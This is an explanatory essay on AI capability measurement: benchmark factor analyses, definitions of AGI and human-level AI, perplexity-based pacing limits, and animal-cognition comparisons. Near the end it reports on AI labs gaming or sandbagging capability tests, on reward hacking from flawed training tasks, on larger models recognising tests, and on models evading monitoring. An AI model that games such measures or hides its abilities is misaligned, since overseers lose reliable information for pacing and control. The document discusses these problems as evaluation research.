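Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks into one "general capability" score, which Epoch compares to an IQ test. Few models have been tested on all the benchmarks, so Epoch estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, using the item response formula for whole benchmarks instead of single questions. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. For example, with a slope of 1, a newer model that scores 88% on an easy benchmark is 2 units ahead of an old model that scores 50%. If the newer model scores 27% on a hard benchmark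 and the latest model scores 73%, the latest is 2 units ahead of the newer model and therefore 4 units ahead of the old one.

Adding the two gaps makes sense only if both benchmarks measure the same thing. If the easy one tests knowledge of facts and the hard one tests planning, the 4 units combine gains in two different abilities. Epoch AI justifies using a single scale by pointing to the correlations between benchmarks. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

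Epoch AI has also found signs of a second, much smaller dimension. Models at one end of it are good at tasks that require many actions but weaker at vision and mathematics. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names it after Anthropic's Claude models. The dimension is only slightly larger than one would expect from random data, so it could be noise.

Researchers disagree about how many factors underlie the scores. One study of 29 models on 27 tasks found three, for reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight in 60 models on 44 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one in 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and it accounted for 75% of the variation. Zhu notes that the number depends on both the data and the statistical rule for deciding when to stop adding factors.

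### Whether different abilities have different scores

If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should usually rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Desai and colleagues checked this with their 53 models and 48 of their 56 benchmarks, after removing those that were saturated or too sensitive to answer format. Except for summarization, benchmarks of different abilities often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks of the same ability did.

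They also looked at individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted whether each was right, giving each model either one ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They then measured how often a right answer got a higher prediction than a wrong one. Using separate abilities improved this by only 1.1 percentage points when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, compared with 1.6 points when both tested reasoning. There was therefore no more reason to separate reasoning from knowledge than to separate one reasoning test from another.

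The method can detect a clear difference between abilities. Models that do well on benchmarks for refusing harmful requests tend to do badly on benchmarks that test whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, and treating the two as separate abilities improved the predictions by 6.2 points. The findings about reasoning and knowledge also held when Desai and colleagues analyzed models from before and after October 2024 separately. But they did not first remove the dominant general dimension, which could hide smaller differences between abilities. Reasoning and knowledge may also be distinct even if companies nearly always improve them together.

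In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the answers of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks, and preferred one that separates a general factor from factors specific to each benchmark. Larger models reliably scored higher on the general factor. Of the six specific factors, only the one for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, rose much with size. So larger models did better at difficult science questions, for example, almost entirely because they scored higher on the general factor.

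Models trained to follow instructions did much better on the additional factor for following instructions and worse, though less consistently, on the one for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Ranking the models by the general factor also changed the top of the leaderboard. Only one model in the original top 1% was still there, while about 90% were still in the top tenth. Even a strong general factor may therefore not show which of the leading models is best.

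### Separating size from ability

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) suspected that the general factor was largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task, such as detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and keeping track of objects as people swap them. In a standard factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Model size alone could predict about 47% of the variation in that factor.

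Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", in which a model's size influences its abilities and its abilities influence its scores. It also relates abilities to scores with an S-shaped curve that allows for guessing, instead of the straight line used in the standard analysis. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors now accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first had most to do with counting and simple formulas, the second with sarcasm and common sense, and the third with problems that take many steps.

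Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion caused by ignoring size. The results don't support this very well, because the S-shaped curve without any information about size gave almost the same split of 41%, 37% and 14%. The three new factors also still rise with size. The structured model predicted unseen tasks better than an existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was well within the range of chance. Size does explain some of the agreement between tasks, but most of it remained when Kearns adjusted for size, with the average correlation falling from 0.64 to 0.48.

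### Two tests that disagree

Companies now also publish scores on benchmarks meant to resemble paid work. Zhu asked whether four of these "economic" benchmarks measure anything that other benchmarks do not. Zhu took the data from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026. The main analysis used the 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks, so a model run at different levels of effort counts more than once. Zhu set the hypotheses and pass marks before the analysis and reported which hypotheses failed.

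The structural test required the economic benchmarks to form a separate factor, and they did not. The standard rule for choosing the number of factors supported only one for all 12 benchmarks. When Zhu extracted three anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation.

The predictive test hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. The average of the 11 explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement was small but larger than chance would readily explain, so by this test one number was not enough to summarize performance. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than the average did, so the result does not show that the economic benchmarks are different in this respect. The single average did better than three factors with a different family of prediction methods, which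 fit the data less well.

The two tests can disagree because a second dimension has to be large to count as a factor in a sample of 96, but a much smaller one can still improve predictions slightly. Zhu's results are what one would expect if the benchmarks mostly share one dimension and also contain some finer structure.

The size of the first factor also depends on technical choices. An S-shaped transformation raised Zhu's first factor to 92%, although a similar one broke up Kearns's dominant factor. Percentages from such studies therefore can't be compared directly with each other or with the 40 to 50% for people.

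### Why a factor across models is not an ability inside one

A factor describes how the members of a group differ. Among cars on sale, those with a higher top speed also tend to accelerate and brake better, because makers who spend more on the engine usually spend more on the brakes. Factor analysis would probably find a general factor of car performance. But no single part of a car produces all three abilities, and fitting better brakes won't make it accelerate faster.

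AI companies also improve many things at once. A company with a larger budget can train a larger model, collect more examples of both mathematics and programming, and hire more people to fix whatever the last model did badly. Krakauer points out that models learn from much of the same internet text, and that companies work to raise scores on well-known benchmarks. Any of these could make scores on different tests rise together, even if no single ability causes it.

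Scores on two tests can be highly correlated just because both rise over time. Suppose two skills are unrelated, but companies raise the average score on each by 10 points a year. Individual models vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently for each skill. The two scores will have a correlation of about 0.84 among models released evenly over four years, but only about 0.25 among models released within a single year. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

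Much of the general factor remains after researchers adjust for models' release dates. Krakauer found that the largest component fell from 90% of the variation to 77% across 19 models and five benchmarks. In Zhu's data, the first factor fell from 74.5% to 59.6% of the shared variation, but with so few models, the true change could have been anywhere from a slight rise to a fall of about 33 points. If newer models really do have more of a general ability, the adjustment wrongly removes that difference too. It also doesn't remove differences between companies that released models at the same time with very different budgets.

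Models are not independent of one another either. Hardy and colleagues note that many entries on their leaderboard are modified versions or mixtures of a few original models. If 100 versions of a strong model and 100 versions of a weak one take a set of tests, almost every pair of tests will correlate strongly, but the correlations will mostly reflect the difference between two models. This problem does not explain every result, because when Zhu kept only one entry per original model, the first factor's share rose to 90%.

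Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as companies have begun to specialize. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024. But the later group contains only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm the change.

Other evidence for specialization comes from the correlations that remain after the general component is removed. Among five benchmarks, the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. Most of this result follows from arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in the general component, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero, and some can be high only if others are low. If the remainders also vary equally, their average correlation must be −1/4 whatever the original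 scores were. The positive correlations that remained between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

A general factor also covers only the kinds of task used to calculate it. Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks that needed human graders or more than one exchange with the model, so their results can't show whether models that reason well in a single reply also do well in a week-long negotiation. The *ADELE technical blog* adds that psychologists spent decades finding tests that cover most of human intelligence, and that AI may need a different set of tests.

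### Prediction without a common cause

Someone who only wants to predict scores may not care what causes the factor. An insurer can use a driver's age to predict accidents without knowing whether inexperience or recklessness causes them. Zhu's simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores on tests that resemble paid work, which is useful to anyone without time to run those tests.

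The 77% applies to a group that includes both weak and strong models. Buyers usually choose among the best few, whose averages are much closer together. If those averages are only a quarter as spread out as the whole group's, and the prediction errors stay the same size, the average will explain only about 17% of the differences between these models. It would be useful for ruling out weak models but would not help much in choosing between two strong ones.

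Predictions from a factor also depend on companies continuing to build models in a similar way. If a company trains a model specifically for the benchmarks in the index, the factor will overestimate how well that model does other work, even if it predicted the performance of earlier models well.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Experiments on a single model would be more informative than more correlations from the same kinds of benchmark, which won't show whether each model has one general ability or many abilities that companies improve together. Researchers could train copies of the model on different subjects, such as geometry or chemistry, and give every copy the full set of tests. If there is one general ability and the training strengthens it, scores should rise on all the tests that depend heavily on the general factor. If training on geometry raises only geometry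 scores, it may have missed the general ability, but repeated results like this across many subjects would count against there being one.

A broad improvement would be harder to interpret, because Spearman would expect it and so would Thomson if the tests shared many small abilities. Researchers could look for these abilities by switching off parts of the model. If the model has many small abilities, switching off different parts should lower different scores, whereas damage to a general ability should lower every score. In people, brain damage often impairs one ability and spares others.

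Researchers could also test the factor's predictions on tasks that companies have not tried to improve. The factor should still predict success fairly well if it reflects a general ability, but much less well if it mostly reflects effort spread across popular benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra placed second on the Intelligence Index but scored below chance at choosing between research proposals. That result fits the second explanation, though one model's result on a small test is weak evidence. A better test would fix the predictions in advance for dozens of models, on tasks unlike any in the index.

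## What "human-level" has to specify

Companies, governments and journalists often want to know whether AI has reached a certain level, most often "human-level". They can't learn this from a ranking of models against one another. Ngo's definition of t-AGI shows that such a threshold needs a time limit. The threshold also needs several other conditions.

Suppose a software company says that its program translates contracts at human level. It may have compared the program with a bilingual student who had twenty minutes and no dictionary, or with a firm of legal translators who had a week and checked one another's work. The claim could easily be true in the first case and false in the second. To make it checkable, the company would have to state:

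- *Tasks*: which languages and kinds of contract, and who picked them.
- *People*: typical adults, working translators, the best translator alive, or the whole profession, whose members together know far more than any one of them.
- *Preparation and pay*: whether these people could practice, and whether they had a reason to try hard.
- *Time, tools and cost*: how long each side had, what it could look up, and how much it could spend. A program that matches a $200 translator at a cost of $400 has reached human level in quality but not in price.
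- *Attempts and reliability*: whether the best of several tries counts, and how often the program has to succeed.
- *Combination*: how results for many contracts and languages add up to one verdict.

### Which people, and how much time

MMLU, a 2020 benchmark, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who created it, reported two human scores. People without special expertise, recruited on an online job site, got 34.5% right. The team estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real candidates on each subject's exam, or an educated guess when it couldn't find that figure. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, which is above human level by the first standard and 46 points below it by the second. No single person should be expected to reach the second, because it requires a top doctor's score in medicine and a top lawyer's score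 in law.

The time limit can also determine whether humans or AI agents score higher. In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks that it gave to human experts and AI agents. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the agents. Current models would do much better, but even in 2024 the two-hour result alone would have given the wrong idea of the agents.

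### How testers measure the human score

A human baseline is itself a measurement, and often a poor one. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist they drew from the literature on measurement. They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support robust comparisons, although people often use such baselines to call a model "superhuman". Common problems were small samples, convenience samples, and missing details about who took part and under what conditions.

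A small sample gives only a rough estimate of average human performance. Suppose five people take a test and average 70 points, with a standard deviation of 15. The 95% confidence interval for their population's average runs from about 51 to 89. A model that scores 80 has beaten the average of these five people, but that is weak evidence that it would beat the population's average.

Wei and colleagues recommend that testers first name the population they care about, then recruit a large enough sample of it. People and models should answer the same items and be scored by the same rules. Testers should also control how much effort people put in, report the uncertainty in both scores, and publish enough detail for others to check the comparison. This would be expensive for some tests. Testers can afford a baseline of 200 online volunteers, but they may be unable to recruit 200 virologists.

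*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for how AI companies should report tests of chemical and biological capabilities, allows a company to omit a human baseline if it explains why a human comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible and gives another point of reference, such as the scores of earlier models or experts' judgments. A company that has a baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how it recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Readers could then tell, for example, if a baseline described as expert came from students without internet access.

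### Averages, weak spots and repeated success

Even with perfect human scores, a tester who measures many abilities has to combine them. Take ten abilities, each scored as a percentage of the human level. A system has 100% on nine of them, and its score on the tenth varies:

| Tenth ability | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 1% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 50% |

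The average treats abilities as interchangeable, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. That may be reasonable when the tasks are separate, as when a translation agency uses a program for French and sends the Korean work to a person. It is misleading when one job needs all ten abilities. A surgeon with no control over her hands can't operate, but she would still average 90% if her other nine abilities were perfect. The minimum suits that case better, but it gives the same score to a system that lacks one ability and a system that lacks all ten. The geometric mean is a compromise, but it behaves strangely near zero. If nine abilities are at 100%, raising the tenth from 0% to 1% lifts the total from 0% to 63%.

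Reliability raises a similar problem over a series of tasks. A system that succeeds at a task 90% of the time, with independent failures, completes five in a row 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To complete all five 90% of the time, it would need to succeed at each about 98% of the time. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide to the scores in companies' announcements, describes two ways of scoring repeated attempts. *Pass@k* counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* only if all k succeed. For the system above, pass@5 is 99.999% and pass^5 is 59%.

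Both figures could appear in an honest report. Pass@5 would be fair for someone looking for a proof that a computer can check, and pass^5 for someone who wants a program to file five tax returns without supervision. If accountants also get 90% of returns right, then 59% for five in a row is human level, unless the accountants notice and fix their mistakes and the program doesn't.

### Five definitions of AGI

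OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition covers physical work, since much paid work is physical, but it doesn't specify how to measure "most". Imagine an economy of 60 cleaners who earn $30,000 a year and 40 engineers who earn $100,000. If a system outperforms all the engineers and none of the cleaners, it outperforms humans at 40% of the work measured by number of workers, and 69% measured by pay.

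*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Skilled" means having the skill in question, so Morris and colleagues would compare a program that translates Danish into Polish with people who know both languages. To count as AGI at one of these levels, a system has to reach it across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They considered the ChatGPT of 2023 an emerging AGI. They left open which tasks belong in the range and what proportion a system must master.

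*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) makes those choices. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. According to the paper, even a system scoring 90% would have a kind of amnesia if the missing 10 points were for memory storage. GPT-4 also scored zero for storage, so a geometric mean of the ten scores would give both models 0% and hide the considerable progress between them.

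A later Google DeepMind team, which again included Morris, proposed something closer to a full specification. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten faculties:

- eight basic ones: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and movement, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning
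- two that combine them: problem solving and social cognition

Testers would measure each faculty with several private tasks in different formats, and give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. People and machines would get the same instructions, response format and tools. The resulting profile would show what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues don't average these percentages. They expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

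They describe a system above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This understates its performance, because it would outperform a different half in each faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. The faculties are surely related, but even if one general factor accounted for half of the variation in each, as on many intelligence tests, only about 1 person in 11 would qualify. Under the same assumption, roughly 1 in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile in all ten.

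A representative sample of adults also makes the standard easier to meet for specialized skills. Most adults can't translate Danish into Polish at all, so a bad translation program would outperform nearly everyone in the sample and still rank near the bottom among translators. The faculties partly avoid this problem because they cover basic abilities instead of trades. Burnell and colleagues say that anyone about to use a system for a particular job should also test it on that job.

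Shane Legg, who co-wrote both of the Google DeepMind papers, has his own threshold, "minimal AGI", which a system meets if it can do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. A "full AGI" could also match the rarest human achievements, such as developing a new theory in physics. He suggests testing a system on a broad set of tasks, then having a team spend a month or more looking for an ordinary cognitive task it can't do. The system fails if the team finds even one, so the rule for combining results is essentially to take the minimum.

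| Definition | Tasks | People | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | economically valuable work | "humans" | "most" |
| Levels of AGI, competent level | wide range of non-physical tasks | median of adults with the skill | left open |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | ten cognitive abilities | a well-educated adult | average |
| Burnell and colleagues | ten cognitive faculties | representative adults with secondary education | a profile, with no total |
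| Legg's minimal AGI | ordinary cognitive tasks | a typical person | no failures that a search can find |

None of the five specifies cost, and only Burnell and colleagues say much about equal conditions. Burnell's and Hendrycks's teams also disagree about what counts as the system. Many AI products, for example, can save notes to a file and look them up weeks later. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole product, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such additions as workarounds that can hide a missing ability. The same product might therefore do well on the Burnell team's memory test and score zero on the Hendrycks team's.

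Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their choice has the drawback of making the intelligence they attribute to a model depend on the harness around it. They compare this to saying that a calculator makes its user more intelligent. This hardly matters to someone who wants to predict what a product will do at work, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the next model will be able to learn a job without elaborate notes.

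### Tasks, occupations and forecast dates

Researchers give very different forecasts for what sounds like the same event. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, meaning machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not when companies would adopt it.

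| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% dates are 69 years apart, although the two events should be close together. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should presumably be able to do every occupation. The group found a similar gap in 2016, when the median forecasts were 45 years for tasks and 122 for occupations.

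Different people answered the two questions, so no individual researcher contradicted themselves. The difference may be partly because those asked about occupations had to think about particular ones first, including surgery and the job they expected to be automated last. Thinking about surgery brings to mind everything a surgeon does besides cutting, such as calming a frightened patient and deciding not to operate. The phrase "every task" may instead bring to mind short, separate exercises like those in a benchmark.

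Researchers gave these dates before the advances of 2025 and 2026, and few would give the same ones today. The gap between them is still a reason to be cautious about any survey on "human-level AI". A newspaper could have told its readers to expect it within 25 years or next century, depending on whether it reported the first question or the second.

### Whether present systems qualify

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks answer yes. They argue that critics hold machines to standards that no person meets. Albert Einstein was generally intelligent, though he couldn't speak Mandarin, and intelligent people misremember things and reason badly. General intelligence, on their view, requires enough breadth and depth, but not perfection, universal skill or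 a humanlike way of working. We attribute it to other people because of what they say and do, and Chen and his colleagues think we should do the same for AI systems that converse fluently, achieve gold-medal scores on olympiad mathematics problems and help with research.

Critics, including Marcus, reply that this confuses good test results with the ability behind them. They think that language models approximate patterns in data, so they are unreliable when circumstances change, and that Chen and his co-authors have reached AGI by lowering the standard. As an argument about results, this has become harder to defend since February, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is difficult to describe as a familiar pattern, even if it turns out to combine known techniques. But the critics can still point to uneven reliability, which a single proof does not address.

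The comparison with Einstein is a good reply to anyone who demands universal skill, but it works less well for abilities that practically everyone has. Einstein could have learned Mandarin, and almost any adult can remember on Friday what they discussed with a new colleague on Monday. A doctor would call a patient's inability to form new memories a severe impairment, not a gap in his education, though she would still call him intelligent, which supports Chen and his co-authors. So the dispute is partly about whether lacking a basic ability disqualifies a system or just lowers its score, and partly about whether a file of notes counts as memory.

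Today's best models clearly meet a definition that requires only the level of an educated adult across a wide range of subjects. They don't meet OpenAI's definition if physical work counts, since the best robots in the laundry test couldn't load a washing machine. Legg's definition and the profile of Burnell and colleagues are harder to apply, because both require a search for weaknesses across all of cognition. Burnell and colleagues say that good private tests hardly exist for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The poor results on Ying and colleagues' games would count against a system by either standard, but the models tested are now a year old.

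### A limit set by how well a model predicts text

A vague threshold does little harm when people are only disagreeing about whether a model is an AGI, but it is a bigger problem when crossing it is supposed to stop a company from building its next model. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such thresholds in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest perplexity as the main measure, alongside other evaluations, and call it their closest approximation to a model's IQ.

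Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of documents. This stage is *pretraining*. They then give the model text that it hasn't seen and record the probability p it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | all tokens before xᵢ)

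and the perplexity is e^L. L itself is the log-perplexity, or *loss*. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, so it is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. Lower is better.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss of OpenAI's models on a private sample of the company's code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came from models with a loss below 0.8, and large numbers of mathematical results began to appear at about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% at a loss of 0.76. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on a first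 limit and not cross it until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring what models do.

This measure remains useful as models improve. Benchmarks from the time of GPT-2 were mostly saturated by GPT-4, but loss has kept falling. The measure also reflects gains in efficiency, which a limit on computing power would miss. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer.

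A limit might also take effect soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

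A loss of 0.70, though, leaves out most of what "human-level" has to specify. It doesn't correspond to a task that anyone cares about, as Pachocki admits, and it has no useful human baseline. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people predict the next token and found that they were worse at it than even a small version of GPT-3. If matching people at prediction were the threshold, AI would have crossed it years ago, when models could barely do arithmetic. Loss can show that one model is further along than another, but the "relative to people" part of Altman and Brockman's proposal has to come from the other evaluations.

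Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss can't reach zero. If the floor is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error, but if the floor is 0.3, it removes only about a sixth. Losses are also hard to compare between companies because they are averages per token, so a company that cuts the same text into smaller pieces will report a lower figure for equally good predictions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a worry that OpenAI's own series may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A shared test set and a common unit, such as loss per character, would remove much of this problem.

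On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit. It measures only pretraining, and the reinforcement learning that follows can make a model far more capable without changing the loss at all. IT之家 gives Kaplan's comparison with scores from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index:

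| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz makes the same point about the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's loss hardly changed. Pachocki had listed this weakness himself, and he proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the objection counts more against a limit on loss alone than against his proposal.

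According to another Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also warns that companies could game the measure with almost no effort, by worsening a model's loss without making the model weaker. Testers normally worry about scores that are too high, but under a limit, a company that wants to continue needs a bad score. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so a single such token in the test would make the loss infinite. A less extreme trick would be to reserve half of the probability for a dummy token that never occurs. This would add ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss, so a loss of 0.76 would become 1.45. The model would then look worse than GPT-3.5, though it would rank the real tokens exactly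 as before.

Kaplan also objects that if companies could no longer improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where flawed training tasks can teach a model to chase points in ways nobody intended. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of these training tasks and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. In automated tests, Anthropic has also found less misaligned behavior in its larger models, although Kaplan, according to IT之家, cautions that these models are better at recognizing tests.

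Besides loss, Kaplan would track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers a limit is supposed to prevent. But a company could also make a model do badly on capability tests, so tracking these measures doesn't solve the problem of gaming.

Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity, as one measure among several. They think auditors would notice crude tricks and the standard could improve over time. They are more worried that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly if someone lifted or broke the limit. To catch subtler gaming, they suggest that auditors read the training code and data and try to bring out hidden abilities with further training. Pachocki's post doesn't say who would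 do this, and without such an auditor, each company would report a number it had a strong reason to make worse.

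## Comparing species, and comparing humans with machines

A comparison between people and a machine can be unfair even if both answer the same questions. Psychologists first ran into this problem with animals. If a goldfish fails a task that a rat learns in an afternoon, the goldfish may be less intelligent, but it may also be less hungry, or unable to tell apart the two colored panels used in the task.

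### Too much credit and too little

In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called *Morgan's canon*, that researchers should not explain an animal's behavior by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it reasonably well. Morgan had watched his dog Tony learn to open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony liked to put his head through the railings to look at the road. One day he happened to do it under the latch and lifted it, and over the following weeks he went to the right spot sooner and sooner. A visitor who hadn't seen him learn might have thought that he understood latches.

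The horse Clever Hans fooled people who ignored this kind of explanation. After Pfungst worked out that Hans was reading faces, he took the horse's place. He asked people to think of a number, tapped with his hand, and stopped when he saw a tiny movement of the person's head. This worked with nearly all of the 25 people he tried it on, so the risk was not limited to one horse and his trainer. One remedy is to take the questioner out of the room. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (Muramatsu and Matsuzawa, 2023) describes sessions in which a computer sets the task and an automatic feeder delivers rewards of raisin or apple.

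A researcher who follows Morgan's canon and always prefers the lower explanation will rarely give an animal too much credit but will often give it too little. In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail took the concern about giving too little credit nearly to its limit. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, quote his conclusion that there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates". This *null hypothesis*, which two of his critics called an epitaph for their field, excluded humans, who he thought had a special capacity for language. Where one species did better than another, Macphail attributed the difference to *contextual variables*, such as eyesight, the movements a task requires, or how much the animal wants the reward.

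Researchers cannot make contextual variables such as hunger equal across species. A day without food affects a goldfish and a rat differently, and there is no way to check that they are equally hungry. In the 1960s the psychologist M. E. Bitterman suggested varying such conditions systematically instead. If the fish fails whether it is slightly, moderately or very hungry, hunger is probably not the reason.

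Bitterman used this method on *reversal learning*, in which an animal learns that food is behind the left panel, then the right, then the left again. Rats learn faster with each reversal. In his early experiments fish showed no such improvement, but in later ones, including some from his own laboratory, goldfish did improve under other conditions. Systematic variation can rule out only the explanations that researchers have thought to test.

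*Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) tests a prediction of Macphail's idea. If contextual variables explain every difference in performance between species, distantly related species should differ most, because it is hardest to design one task that suits both. But parrots and crows do about as well as great apes on several tests that the apes' closer relatives fail. In one, a researcher puts food in a container, moves the container behind a series of screens, and then shows that it is empty, so the animal has to infer where the food is. Great apes, parrots and members of the crow family can do this, while the four lemur species tested could find the food only if they saw it move.

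The lemurs succeeded on the easier version, so they evidently wanted the food and could see the screens. Poor eyesight or lack of interest is therefore unlikely to explain their failure on the harder version.

### Ayumu's memory

The best-known claim that an animal beats humans at a mental task concerns Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University. Inoue and Matsuzawa reported it in 2007 in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*. Researchers had taught Ayumu and five other chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in ascending order. In the memory test, five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared in random places for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them. The chimpanzee then had to touch the squares in ascending order of the numerals they hid. A random guess would be right one time in 120.

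The numerals stayed on the screen for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The shortest duration is about as long as a single eye movement, too short to look from one numeral to the next. Inoue and Matsuzawa compared Ayumu with his mother, Ai, and nine university students. Ayumu got about 80% right at every duration. At 210 milliseconds, Ai and the students scored between 20 and 40%. At 650 milliseconds, the difference between Ayumu and the students was not statistically significant. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than adult humans.

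They said they had compared the species "under exactly identical conditions". The screen and procedure were the same, but Ayumu had more preparation. He took ten sessions of 50 trials at each duration, while each student took one. The extra sessions probably explain little, because Ayumu did equally well at all three durations from the first session. But he had also practiced a similar task beforehand, in which the other numerals disappeared when he touched the first one, and the students had not.

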